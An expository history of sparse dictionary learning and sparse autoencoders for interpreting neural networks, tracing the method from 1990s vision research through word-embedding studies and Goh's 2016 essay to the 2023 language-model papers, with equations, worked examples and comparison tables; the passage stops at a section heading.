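# How several research groups came to use sparse dictionary methods on neural networks

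## What sparse dictionary methods do

In September and October 2023, two teams showed that sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to reproduce the internal activity of a larger one, extract readable components from language models. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues studied two small open models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a one-layer model they had trained at the AI company Anthropic in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Researchers had already applied related methods to word vectors for years.

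Several groups arrived at the method at nearly the same time. The idea may already have been obvious, needing only people with the time, labour and computers to carry it out, or it may have taken a rare insight. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what the method does and which parts of it were already old in 2023, as most were.

### Activations, features and superposition

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers and transforms those lists layer by layer. The list it computes at one layer for one piece of input is called an activation. An activation with 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space. Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produce one activation per token at every layer. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer reads from a running sum of vectors, called the residual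 stream, and adds its output to that sum. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP layers process each token separately through neurons, units that each output a single number.

A word embedding is a fixed vector that an algorithm learns for each word from the words that occur near it in a large body of text. The word "bank" has the same embedding in every sentence, whereas a transformer's activation for it changes with the context. Word embeddings gave researchers early reason to think that directions in such spaces carry meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) repeats the standard example, in which subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives the vector for "queen", as though one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. A feature, in this sense, is a direction in activation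 space that stands for one property of the input.

Looking for features in a transformer's individual neurons is the obvious approach, but it often fails. One neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The forum essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists earlier observations of polysemantic neurons in image models from 2013 onwards, along with a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues, who found that neurons in a small language model fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

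One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores features along nearly perpendicular directions and can therefore hold more features than it has dimensions. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, the features interfere, and each active feature looks like faint activity in many others. If only a few features are active for any one token, the interference stays small and the benefit of storing more features outweighs it.

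A layer can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, which lie along the diagonals (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). Each neuron responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic, but the features are at right angles, so a rotation can align each one with its own neuron. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so no rotation can give every feature its own neuron.

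### The equation and the training cost

The groups that worked on this problem all assumed some version of the same decomposition. In the notation of Bricken and colleagues it reads

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $b$ is an offset that is the same for every input, each $d_i$ is a direction of length one, and the coefficient $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in $x$. The full set of directions is the dictionary. Depending on the paper, each direction is called an atom, factor or feature. Finding a dictionary such that each data vector needs only a few of its entries is called sparse coding, mostly by neuroscientists, or dictionary learning, mostly by computer scientists. Bricken and colleagues wrote of the formula that "this decomposition is not new".

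The formula does not settle much on its own. When the dictionary is overcomplete, meaning that it has more directions than the data has dimensions, infinitely many sets of coefficients can reproduce the same $x$ exactly. The training cost narrows the choice by putting a price on the coefficients:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The vector $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, the right-hand side of the first equation, and training minimises the average of $\mathcal{L}$ over the data. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute sizes of the coefficients, weighted by $\lambda$. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, explain that a high $\lambda$ drives more coefficients to zero but loses information, while a low $\lambda$ gives accurate reconstructions from features that are harder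 to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues explain that the directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the coefficients correspondingly smaller.

A case in two dimensions shows the penalty at work. Take three directions:

- $d_1 = (1, 0)$
- $d_2 = (-0.5, 0.866)$
- $d_3 = (-0.5, -0.866)$

The directions $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, which Elhage and colleagues give as the best way to store three equally important and equally rare features in a plane. With $b$ set to zero, the point (2, 0) equals $2d_1$. It also equals $3d_1 + d_2 + d_3$, because 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2 and the vertical parts of $d_2$ and $d_3$ cancel. Both descriptions have zero reconstruction error, but their L1 penalties are 2 and 5, so minimising the penalty selects the description with one feature. Because the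 three directions sum to zero, adding any positive amount $t$ to all three coefficients leaves the point unchanged and raises the penalty by $3t$.

Penalizing absolute sizes instead of squares can change which coefficients are chosen. If negative coefficients are allowed, the sum of squares is smallest for 4/3, −2/3 and −2/3, which also reproduce (2, 0) but use all three directions. Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014), in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, explain the difference by analogy with a force. An L1 penalty pulls a coefficient towards zero with the same strength however small the coefficient has become, so many coefficients reach zero, whereas the pull of a squared penalty weakens as the coefficient shrinks.

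That constant pull also shrinks the coefficients that stay nonzero. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the best coefficient for the point (2, 0) is 1.9, because raising it to 2 would add 0.02 to the penalty and reduce the error by only 0.01.

The triangle also shows why the method needs sparse data. If all three features are active at equal strength, they sum to (0, 0), which is also the activation when none is active, so no algorithm can tell the two cases apart.

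The training objective does not measure whether a learned direction, or feature, matches something a person would recognise, so researchers check this afterwards. They read the texts on which the feature is most active, or they compute an automated interpretability score, which Cunningham and colleagues took from earlier work by Bills and colleagues. To compute the score, a language model reads samples of text on which the feature is active and writes an explanation. The model then uses that explanation to predict the feature's activity on other samples, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

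### Solving for each point, or training an encoder

Once the dictionary is known, the coefficients for each $x$ still have to be computed. The older approach runs a small optimisation for every data point. FISTA, a standard solver for problems with an L1 penalty, starts from a guess and adjusts the coefficients to reduce the reconstruction error. It then shrinks each coefficient toward zero by a fixed amount, setting to zero any that would cross it. It repeats these steps many times, with some momentum from earlier rounds. k-SVD learns the dictionary as well, by alternating between two steps. It first holds the directions fixed and searches for a few coefficients for each data point. It then refits the directions one at a time, without changing which directions each data point uses.

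A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with a second set of learned weights, the encoder, which produces all the coefficients in one step:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W(x - b) + c)$$

The matrix $W$ and the vector $c$ are learned. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so no coefficient is negative. The other half of the network, the decoder, computes $b + \sum_i f_i d_i$. Gradient descent adjusts both halves together to lower the loss $\mathcal{L}$.

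In the triangle example, the shortcut can find the right features but get their strengths wrong. Suppose the encoder's weights are the directions themselves, and $b$ and $c$ are zero. For the point (2, 0), the products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, and the ReLU turns these into coefficients of 2, 0 and 0, which are correct. If two features are active at strength 1, then $x = d_1 + d_2 = (0.5, 0.866)$. The products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the encoder returns 0.5, 0.5 and 0. These are the right features at half their strength, because $d_1$ and $d_2$ point partly away from each other, so each reduces the other's product.

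If we ignore the small penalty and the momentum, an iterative solver that keeps its coefficients non-negative can start with the same step. It also reaches 0.5 and 0.5 after one round. Half of $x$ is still missing, so later rounds raise the coefficients to 0.75, then 0.875, and so on towards 1. The encoder is in effect the first round of a solver, with weights trained to make that single round go as far as it can. Other weights would fix this case but make others worse, since the exact coefficients follow a different formula in each sector of the plane and one linear step with a ReLU cannot match them all. Bricken and colleagues call their encoder an "amortized" approximation to stronger algorithms because, once it is trained, each new data point takes little computation. They trained on 8 billion activations, and running many rounds for each would take a lot of computation.

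Neither approach guarantees that the dictionary it finds is the only good one. Mairal and colleagues point out that the problem is convex in either the coefficients or the directions when the other is fixed, but not in both at once, so different starting points can lead to different dictionaries. The classic theorems on recovering sparse coefficients assume that the directions overlap little, and learned dictionaries generally break that assumption.

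Groups that ran a solver and groups that trained an autoencoder were minimising much the same objective, so switching methods changed the engineering more than the idea. Sparse autoencoders also predate 2023. In a survey of earlier work in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) list sparse autoencoders by Ng in 2011 and by Makhzani and Frey in 2014.

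### From the visual cortex to the textbook

The idea of learning the dictionary came from the study of vision. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to edges at a particular place, angle and scale. Olshausen and Field proposed an explanation in June 1996 in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*. They wrote an image patch as a weighted sum of basis functions and minimised the squared error plus a penalty on the coefficients. They tried three penalties, including the absolute value, and all gave similar results. With the absolute value, their loss is the same as the 2023 loss without the offset $b$. They found the coefficients iteratively for each image and adjusted the basis functions by gradient descent over many images.

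They cut ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. After about 400,000 patch presentations, nearly all of the 192 learned functions had become small oriented edges, much like the responses of simple cells. Principal component analysis, which looks for perpendicular directions of greatest variance, had not produced such functions. They also tested the algorithm on artificial images built from known sparse components, some of them not perpendicular, and it recovered those components.

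The 192 functions were fewer than the 256 pixels in a patch, although the algorithm also allowed more functions than pixels. Olshausen and Field studied that case, called overcomplete, in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), where they argued that a sparse code uses only the functions that a given input needs.

According to Mairal and colleagues, signal processing had previously used fixed dictionaries such as wavelets, and Olshausen and Field added the idea of learning the dictionary from the data. The L1 penalty, another ingredient of the method, had a separate history in several fields with little contact between them. Geophysicists used it in the 1970s. Tibshirani popularized it in statistics in 1996 as the Lasso, and Chen and colleagues independently popularized it in signal processing as basis pursuit.

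By 2014, Mairal and colleagues had written a monograph on using sparse dictionary methods to remove noise from images, fill in missing parts of pictures and recognise faces. Elad had already published a textbook of nearly four hundred pages, *Sparse and Redundant Representations* (2010). One reviewer described it as material for an advanced one-semester course for engineering graduates, and another praised the public source code. When Elhage and colleagues discussed sparse coding in 2022 as a possible remedy for superposition, they recommended the textbook as an introduction.

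The algorithm already existed before 2023, so the change may have been in what researchers applied it to. Elhage and colleagues observe that neuroscientists usually think of neurons as the sparse code and the image or sound as the data. Researchers who apply the method to a neural network's insides instead treat the neurons as the dense data and look for a sparse code underneath them.

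## Word embeddings, 2012 to 2018

Dictionary methods reached language through word embeddings. Researchers could download collections that gave each word one list of numbers, often 300 of them, but nobody could say what any single number meant. In *SPINE* (2017), Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues looked up the dimensions on which "mathematics" has its largest values in GloVe, a widely used collection. On one dimension, the other high-scoring words include "intelligence", "government" and "foreign". On another, they include "robes", "aviation" and "dioceses".

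In 2012 Brian Murphy, Partha Talukdar and Tom Mitchell built word vectors that were sparse from the start. They factorised a table of how often words occur near one another, approximating it by the product of two smaller tables. In the table that held the word vectors, they allowed no negative numbers and pushed most entries to zero. Subramanian and colleagues later justified both constraints by arguing that people describe a thing by a few properties it has, and seldom by those it lacks. For example, someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its large bridges but would not add that it has no Statue of Liberty.

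### Longer vectors, mostly zeros

Murphy and his co-authors had to start from the counts. Three years later, a group at Carnegie Mellon University found a way to start from finished vectors of any kind. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, minimised

$$\sum_i \left( \|x_i - D a_i\|^2 + \lambda \|a_i\|_1 \right) + \tau \|D\|^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the dense vector of word $i$, the columns of $D$ are the dictionary directions, and the coefficients $a_i$ become the word's new vector. The first two terms are the 2023 loss without its offset. The third penalizes long directions, because otherwise the loss could be lowered by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the directions to match. Cunningham and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length at one. Faruqui and colleagues tuned $\tau$ until their directions were close to that length.

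They adjusted the coefficients and the dictionary together by gradient descent, with a separate set of coefficients for every word instead of an encoder. Plain gradient steps make coefficients small but rarely exactly zero, so they used a variant that keeps a running average of each coefficient's gradient from the reconstruction error. It sets a coefficient to zero if the absolute value of that average is at most $\lambda$.

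The 300-dimensional GloVe vectors became 3,000-dimensional vectors in which 91% of the entries were zero. That still leaves about 270 nonzero numbers per word, nearly as many as in the dense vectors, so the new vectors are sparse only relative to their length. A set of 50-dimensional vectors became much sparser, with 500 dimensions and 98% zeros, or about ten nonzero numbers per word.

Faruqui and colleagues wanted the new vectors to work better in language software, so they ran seven tests on four collections of word vectors. One test compared the similarity of word pairs with human ratings. In the other six, a simple classifier used the vectors to judge the sentiment of film reviews, sort questions by type, tell apart related newsgroups (such as baseball and hockey) and work out the structure of three-word noun phrases. The new vectors raised the average score from 71.0 to 75.2.

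The gain varied a lot between collections:

| Original vectors | Dimensions before and after | Average score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 300 to 3,000 | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| GloVe | 300 to 3,000 | 76.2 | 79.4 |
| Global Context | 50 to 500 | 61.9 | 67.2 |
| Multilingual | 48 to 960 | 68.1 | 74.8 |

The two collections with the shortest vectors gained the most. A simple classifier has one weight per dimension, so longer vectors give it more weights to fit, and some of the gain may come from length alone. When Faruqui and colleagues made the vectors sparse at their original length, using two cruder methods that round the numbers off, the average fell to 69.0 and 69.8, so sparsity without extra length did not help, at least in those crude forms. When they varied the length of the GloVe dictionary from 300 to 6,000, performance rose up to 3,000 and then tailed off. They did not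 test longer vectors without sparsity.

They also produced a version with only zeros and ones, by forbidding negative coefficients and then setting every positive coefficient to 1. This version scored 4.8 points higher than the original vectors, a slightly larger gain than the version with graded strengths made. For these tasks, nearly all the useful information was in which directions a word used.

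### The senses of a word

A word with several meanings has only one vector. Arora, Li and colleagues at Princeton (2016) studied such vectors in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*. Their example is "tie", which can be a piece of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act. If writers had always spelled these senses differently, as tie1, tie2 and tie3, each would have its own vector. Arora and colleagues claim that the real vector for "tie" is approximately a weighted sum of those three, with weights that depend on how often each sense occurs.

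Arora and colleagues proposed that the vector of an ambiguous word such as "tie" is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have. Those sense vectors can't be observed, so they tested the claim on artificial words whose "senses" they knew. For each of 100 pairs of random words, with widely varying frequency ratios, they replaced every occurrence of either word with one new word and computed its vector, leaving the rest of the vocabulary unchanged. If the claim holds, the new vector should lie in the plane that contains the two original vectors. The cosine of its angle to that plane averaged 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit and a random direction in 300 dimensions would typically score about 0.08. The weight on the more frequent word stayed near 1, and the weight on the rarer word fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the frequency ratio (the correlation was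 −0.67).

The explanation starts from a simple model of how text arises. At each moment the writer is talking about something, which the model represents as a vector $c$ of length one, called a discourse. The probability that word $w$ comes next is proportional to $\exp(c \cdot v_w)$, where $v_w$ is the word's vector, so words whose vectors point the same way as $c$ are the likely ones. The discourse drifts slowly, and neighbouring words therefore tend to share a subject. The model leads to a training rule much like an older one, in which the product of two words' vectors should match their pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

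$$v_\chi \cdot v_w \approx \log \frac{\Pr(\chi, w)}{\Pr(\chi)\Pr(w)}$$

The right-hand side compares how often $\chi$ and $w$ occur near each other with how often they would do so by chance.

Now merge a word $w_1$ with a rarer, unrelated word $w_2$, and let $r$ be the frequency of $w_2$ divided by that of $w_1$. Because the two are unrelated, almost every other word occurs near one of them and not near both. Take a neighbour of $w_1$. It occurs near the merged word exactly as often as it did near $w_1$, but the merged word is $1 + r$ times as common, so the PMI drops by $\log(1 + r)$. For a neighbour of $w_2$ the PMI drops by $\log(1 + 1/r)$. The merged vector therefore needs almost the same products with the first set of neighbours as $v_1$ had, and somewhat smaller products with the second set than $v_2$ had. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are perpendicular, which Arora and colleagues assume for unrelated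 words, a sum of the two with each slightly shortened meets both demands:

$$v_w \approx \left(1 - c_1 \log(1 + r)\right) v_1 + \left(1 - c_2 \log(1 + 1/r)\right) v_2$$

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small. If both are 0.1 and $w_2$ is a hundred times rarer than $w_1$, the weights are 0.999 and 0.54, so the rarer sense still contributes at more than half strength. Arora and colleagues consider the logarithm the key to their method because it keeps rare senses detectable above the noise.

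In the 2018 version of the paper, they derived a simpler result from a variant of the model, in which each sense's weight is its share of the word's occurrences. In that variant, a word's vector is a linear function of the average of the vectors around it. Merging two words pools their contexts, so the average context of the merged word is the frequency-weighted average of the two. Because the function is linear, the merged word's vector is the same weighted average of the two words' vectors. The two results differ on rare senses, since the simpler one would give the rare word in the example a weight of about 0.01. The weights they measured in 2016 fit the logarithmic formula better.

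Knowing that the vector for "tie" is a sum isn't enough to recover its parts, because infinitely many sets of vectors add up to the same total. Arora and colleagues got around this by analyzing the whole vocabulary at once. Each sense of a word belongs to a discourse, such as clothing or sport, that it shares with many other words. A modest set of discourse vectors should therefore be enough to represent all words, with only a few needed for each. They ran k-SVD on the 300-dimensional vectors of about 60,000 words and settled on roughly 2,000 directions, which they called atoms of discourse, with at most five per word. This hard limit replaces the L1 penalty.

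For "tie" the five atoms have these nearest words:

- trousers, blouse, waistcoat
- season, teams, winning
- scoreline, goalless, equaliser
- wires, cables, wiring
- operatic, soprano, mezzo

The opera atom is a mistake, and Arora and colleagues note that the last atom or two are often wrong. This is partly because the algorithm can use up to five atoms for each word, however many senses the word has, and it tends to use all five. "Bank" received atoms for finance and rivers, but also one whose nearest words include "hermetic" and "occult".

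Since the problem has many local solutions, they ran the algorithm five times from different random starting points. About two thirds of the atoms in one run had a near-duplicate in the others. They merged the runs, dropped the unstable atoms and removed about a tenth of the atoms as meaningless, including one group made up of the surnames of people called Albert, which left 2,095 atoms. They did not constrain the sign of the coefficients, but nearly all came out positive, whereas Murphy and the later autoencoder groups imposed this as a constraint.

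To measure how well the atoms matched real senses, they had students collect 704 senses of 200 ambiguous words, mostly from dictionaries, and describe each sense by eight related words. They then gave the algorithm 20 senses at a time, a few belonging to the word being tested and the rest to other words, and had it pick out the word's own senses. When it picked four, 63% of its picks were correct and it found 70% of the true senses. With random picks, those figures would be about 18% and 20%. Graduate students who were not native speakers of English did about as well as the algorithm. When the algorithm used Murphy's vectors instead of theirs and made three picks, both figures were 23 points lower.

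They also applied sparse coding to the atoms themselves, representing each atom with at most two of 200 directions. The atom for biochemistry was approximately the sum of a biology direction and a chemistry direction.

### An autoencoder for word vectors

Earlier groups had all used a solver or a factorisation. Subramanian and colleagues, also at Carnegie Mellon, instead trained a neural network with one hidden layer. It computes 1,000 hidden values from a word's 300 numbers, then reconstructs the 300 numbers from those values. The hidden values are the new word vector. The group called the network a denoising k-sparse autoencoder. "Denoising" means that they added random noise to each input during training to make the hidden values more robust. "k-sparse" means that only about $k$ hidden units should be active for any one word.

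Their hidden units use a capped ReLU, which also turns anything above 1 into 1. The loss has three parts:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \|x - \tilde{x}\|^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_h \max(0, \rho_h - \rho^*)^2 + \frac{\lambda_2}{N} \sum_x \sum_h z_h (1 - z_h)$$

The first part is the reconstruction error, averaged over the $N$ words. The second penalizes each hidden unit $h$ whose average activation $\rho_h$ across all words exceeds a target $\rho^*$ of 0.15. The third penalizes every value $z_h$ that is neither 0 nor 1.

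The third part of the loss is there because a unit's average response doesn't show whether the unit is sparse. A unit that responds to four words with 1, 1, 0 and 0 has an average of 0.5. So does a unit that responds to all four with 0.5 and therefore doesn't distinguish among them. The second part of the loss gives both units the same penalty. The third gives the first unit no penalty and the second a penalty of 0.25 for each word. Adding this term increased sparsity by 22% on the GloVe vectors and by 67% on the word2vec vectors, with about the same reconstruction error.

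Subramanian and colleagues also tried the L1 penalty and rejected it. To get equally coherent dimensions, they had to weight it so heavily that reconstruction suffered. They objected, too, that it ignores how activity is spread across units, because the total is the same whether one of two units accounts for all the activity or both are equally active. Their replacement, $z(1 - z)$, equals $z - z^2$, so summed over the units it is the L1 penalty minus the sum of squares. Near zero it pushes a value down just as L1 does. Above one half it pushes the value up towards 1, whereas a plain L1 penalty would shrink it.

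The architecture is close to that of the autoencoders of 2023. Bricken and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues differed from each other on some of the same points:

| Part | Subramanian and colleagues, 2017 | Cunningham and colleagues, 2023 | Bricken and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Fixed vectors of 15,000 words | Activations of small language models | Activations of 512 neurons in a one-layer model |
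| Hidden units per input dimension | 3.3 | 2 in the main readability test | About 8 |
| Hidden activation | ReLU capped at 1 | ReLU | ReLU |
| Decoder weights | Separate from the encoder's | The encoder's weights, transposed | Separate from the encoder's |
| Length of each direction | Free | Fixed at one | Fixed at one |
| Sparsity cost | Average and partial sparsity terms | L1 penalty | L1 penalty |
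| Noise on the input | Yes | No | No |

An engineer could turn the 2017 network into either of the 2023 ones in an afternoon. The most important change would probably be to limit the length of the directions. Subramanian and colleagues set no limit, which leaves a loophole in their loss that Faruqui and colleagues had closed. If all hidden values shrink to a hundredth of their size and the decoder weights grow a hundredfold, the reconstruction stays the same and both sparsity terms fall almost to nothing. Training may never lead there, but the loss as written allows it.

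The cap at 1 is a more deliberate difference. It suits a yes-or-no property, such as whether a word relates to universities, better than a feature that varies in strength. The ReLU of 2023 sets no upper limit on a feature's strength.

The groups also chose the number of hidden units differently. Subramanian and colleagues found that 2,000 or more units made the dimensions easier to interpret but greatly reduced performance on language tasks, and they settled on 1,000. They pointed out that, in the extreme case, a network could give every word its own unit, which would be perfectly interpretable but nearly useless. Bricken and colleagues had no such downstream task to consider and expanded their 512 neurons to more than 4,000 features.

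### Whether people could read the dimensions

Both Carnegie Mellon groups checked readability with the word-intrusion test, which Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) had introduced in *Reading Tea Leaves* for topic models, programs that sort the words of a document collection into themes. A judge sees five words in random order. Four are the highest-scoring words on one dimension. The fifth, called the intruder, is in the bottom half of that dimension but the top tenth of another. If the dimension stands for something, the intruder is easy to spot. A judge who guesses at random will be right 20% of the time. In one of Faruqui and colleagues' questions, the words were "naval", "industrial", "technological", "marine" and the intruder, "identity".

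Faruqui and colleagues asked three judges 100 questions on dense vectors and 100 on sparse ones. The judges averaged 57% accuracy on the dense vectors and 71% on the sparse ones, and each judge did better on the sparse ones. The paper's text describes these figures as agreement between the judges, but its table lists agreement separately, at 70% for dense vectors and 77% for sparse.

Subramanian and colleagues ran the test on a larger scale, with 5,400 answers from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Three workers answered each question and the majority decided. They included sparse vectors that they had made with Faruqui and colleagues' method:

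| Percentage of intruders found | Faruqui and colleagues' test (four collections) | Subramanian and colleagues' test, GloVe | Subramanian and colleagues' test, word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dense vectors | 57 | 23 | 26 |
| Faruqui and colleagues' sparse vectors | 71 | 28 | 42 |
| SPINE vectors | – | 68 | 75 |

The autoencoder's dimensions were far easier to interpret than the others. Scores in the first two rows fell between the two tests, and on the second test GloVe's own dimensions did barely better than guessing. The most likely cause is the choice of dimensions. Faruqui and colleagues tested the 25 dimensions of each collection on which words varied most, while Subramanian and colleagues tested a random 300 of the 1,000 sparse dimensions and all 300 dense ones. The dimensions with the most variance may well be the most meaningful, in which case the earlier test measured the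 best dimensions in each collection and the later one measured typical ones. The paid strangers who judged the second test may also have taken less care than the three judges in the first.

The comparison between the two sparse methods somewhat favours SPINE. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings to maximise an automatic measure of coherence that tracks human judgement. For the rival method, they used the settings its inventors recommended, which came from a word-similarity task, and cut its dictionary to 1,000 dimensions to match SPINE's.

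In *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain*, Samadi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2020), a group in Isfahan, Iran, compared the two methods on medical text. They trained GloVe and skip-gram vectors on journal articles and made sparse versions of each. They could not find enough qualified people for an intrusion test, so they measured how well the top words of each dimension matched 93 groups of terms from a medical thesaurus. The original GloVe vectors scored 8.6, compared with 9.9 for Faruqui and colleagues' method and 18.1 for SPINE. The three versions ranked in the same order for skip-gram. Faruqui and colleagues' method was the best of the three for classifying patients' forum posts, but by no more than 1.3 percentage points. In both studies SPINE gave more readable dimensions, though its advantage was much smaller on the medical measure, and in neither was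 it clearly better for practical tasks.

### What the groups were after

Faruqui and colleagues wanted better input for language software, which still relied mostly on sparse, discrete features designed by hand. Developers could inspect these features when a program made an error, and hoped to do the same with learned ones. Arora and colleagues wanted a theory of how one vector holds several meanings. They also hoped to help build versions of WordNet, a hand-made database of word senses, for languages that lacked one. Subramanian and colleagues wanted dimensions that people could read, for a reason closest to the concerns of researchers in 2023. Many networks make a prediction by multiplying each number in their last layer by a weight. Subramanian's group argued that explaining the prediction requires knowing what each number stands for.

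None of these researchers was trying to explain a network's computation. The embedding for "bank" combines the financial and river meanings because it summarises every use of the word in the corpus. Arora and colleagues were describing this blend of uses when they wrote that senses lie "in linear superposition". In a transformer, the neighbouring words can settle which meaning applies. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues gave "superposition" its later sense, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The discourse atoms fit that sense too, with about 2,000 of them in 300 dimensions, but Arora and colleagues were studying the vocabulary and were not using the atoms to explain a network.

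SPINE also had less data to learn from. A vocabulary has only one vector per word, which gave SPINE 15,000 examples, whereas Bricken and colleagues had billions.

Subramanian and colleagues ended their paper with a plan to induce sparsity at several hidden layers of more complex networks and study the resulting activations. This reads more like a proposal to train networks to be sparse than to decode networks that were already trained. A group at Berkeley published another dictionary of word vectors in 2019, then turned to transformers.

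## First uses on deeper networks: Goh in 2016 and a Berkeley group in 2019 to 2021

In 2016, three years before the Berkeley group's dictionary of word vectors, Gabriel Goh tried a sparse dictionary method on networks with many layers. His essay *Decoding The Thought Vector*, which he posted on his own website, deals with networks that have two parts. An encoder turns an input, such as a photograph, into a fairly short list of numbers, and a decoder produces an output, such as a caption, from that list alone. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had named such lists "thought vectors".

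Goh started from the work of a researcher named White, who had taken an autoencoder for photographs of faces, picked out some smiling ones by hand and averaged their vectors. The decoder turned this average into a generic, vaguely feminine face with an exaggerated grin on a grey background. Adding the average to the vector of any other face made that face smile. Goh conjectured that a face's whole vector is just a sum of such directions, which he called atoms. The vector for a man with short hair and sunglasses would be the sum of a few atoms, including one for the hair and one for the glasses.

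### How a short vector can hold many atoms

The conjecture raises the same problem that Arora and colleagues had met with "tie", which is that the parts of a sum cannot be recovered from the sum alone. Goh's answer was essentially the argument later made for superposition. If the atoms are at right angles, the dot product of the vector with one atom gives that atom's strength, because the others contribute nothing. This also works for atoms that are only "different enough" from one another, provided that few are present at once, and there can be far more of these atoms than the vector has dimensions.

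A rough calculation shows why it matters that only a few atoms are present in each vector. Suppose there are 2,000 atoms of length one, pointing in random directions in 300 dimensions, which are about the sizes Arora and colleagues used for words. The dot product of two different atoms is typically about 0.06 in size. If five atoms are present at strength 1, the vector's dot product with an absent atom is the sum of five such numbers, typically about 0.13 in size. Its dot product with a present atom is 1, give or take a similar amount. A threshold of 0.5 then separates present from absent atoms quite well, with one false alarm in every nine or ten vectors. If 50 atoms are present, the dot product with an absent atom is typically about 0.41 in size, and more than 200 absent atoms pass the threshold. A proper solver does better than this simple test because it accounts for the overlap between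 atoms, but it also fails once enough atoms are present.

Goh compared the scheme to tagging photographs. Each photograph has a few tags from a long list, and although each tag has a rating, most of the information is in which tags the photograph has. There are about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose five tags out of 2,000, so the choice alone carries about 48 bits. Faruqui and colleagues had similarly found that their vectors of zeros and ones did as well as the graded ones.

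### Faces and captions

Goh found the atoms by running a network's training data through its encoder, collecting the vectors and applying k-SVD, the algorithm that Arora and colleagues had used on word vectors. He decomposed new vectors with orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks the atom that best matches the vector, works out how much of the vector the chosen atoms can account for, and repeats the search on the remainder. He stressed that this needs no special training of the network, unlike methods such as InfoGAN that build separate, readable factors into a network from the start.

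Goh's first experiment used a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images, which Lamb and colleagues had trained on photographs of celebrities. When he rebuilt a face from atoms, the first few gave a generic face, and later ones added the local details that made it recognisable. Adding a single atom to a face changed the angle of the head, the lighting, the expression or the facial hair. Some atoms surprised him, including one for the shape of the face and a large number for foreheads and hair. By searching for photographs in which a particular atom was strong, he also found pictures of people in sunglasses and of faces lit strongly from the front.

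Goh wrote that every vector in the dictionary had meaning, but his evidence was a selection of pictures. He did not report how many vectors made no sense, or any test in which other people judged them.

His second experiment, on the captioning system NeuralTalk2, is more relevant to later work. NeuralTalk2 joined an image-recognition network to a recurrent network, which produced the caption word by word. Goh could give the recurrent network a sum of atoms and read the resulting captions, which helped to show what an atom meant. He could also look at the photographs whose vectors contained the atom.

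One photograph showed toy figures and a keyboard. The system's caption was "a group of four different types of computer equipment", which left out the figures. The vector contained a keyboard atom and another that Goh labelled "skateboarder", which was apparently how the encoder had represented the figures. For another picture, the vector contained atoms for scissors and for a tie, but the caption mentioned only a man in a suit and tie. In both cases, the vector contained information about the missing objects that the decoder had left out, which could not be learned from the captions alone.

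Goh found that this "failure to synthesize" was common. When he combined unrelated atoms, one usually dominated the caption. He added an atom for statues to others, hoping to get a statue of a man on a snowboard, and got "a statue of a man riding a horse". He attributed this to the lack of statues on snowboards in the training data, which led the decoder to produce a more likely sentence. Some atoms did not stand for objects. One meant "a group of", and a similar one seemed to count up to four but also turned "airplanes" into "knives", which he could not explain.

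Atoms in the face network had meanings in both the positive and negative directions, but in NeuralTalk2 the negative coefficients were small and seemed to mean nothing. Goh attributed this to the activation function before the vector, which outputs no negative numbers, so atoms can only add to one another. This may be part of the reason, but it can't be all of it, because Arora and colleagues also got nearly all positive coefficients for word vectors, which can contain negative numbers.

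Goh ended with a list of questions:

- Does the sparse structure come from the data, or from particular network designs?
- Does training discover it, or does the design assume it in some hidden way?
- Does it exist at every layer, or only at the narrow point between an encoder and a decoder?
- Is sparse coding the true model of these vectors, or only an approximation?

Goh also asked how a decoder could use overlapping atoms, and took up a suggestion by Gregor and colleagues that it might carry out a single round of a sparse coding algorithm. The encoders of the 2023 sparse autoencoders work in nearly the same way. Bricken and colleagues were still officially agnostic in 2023 about whether features are real parts of a network or only a convenient description of it.

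### Measuring the effect on sentences

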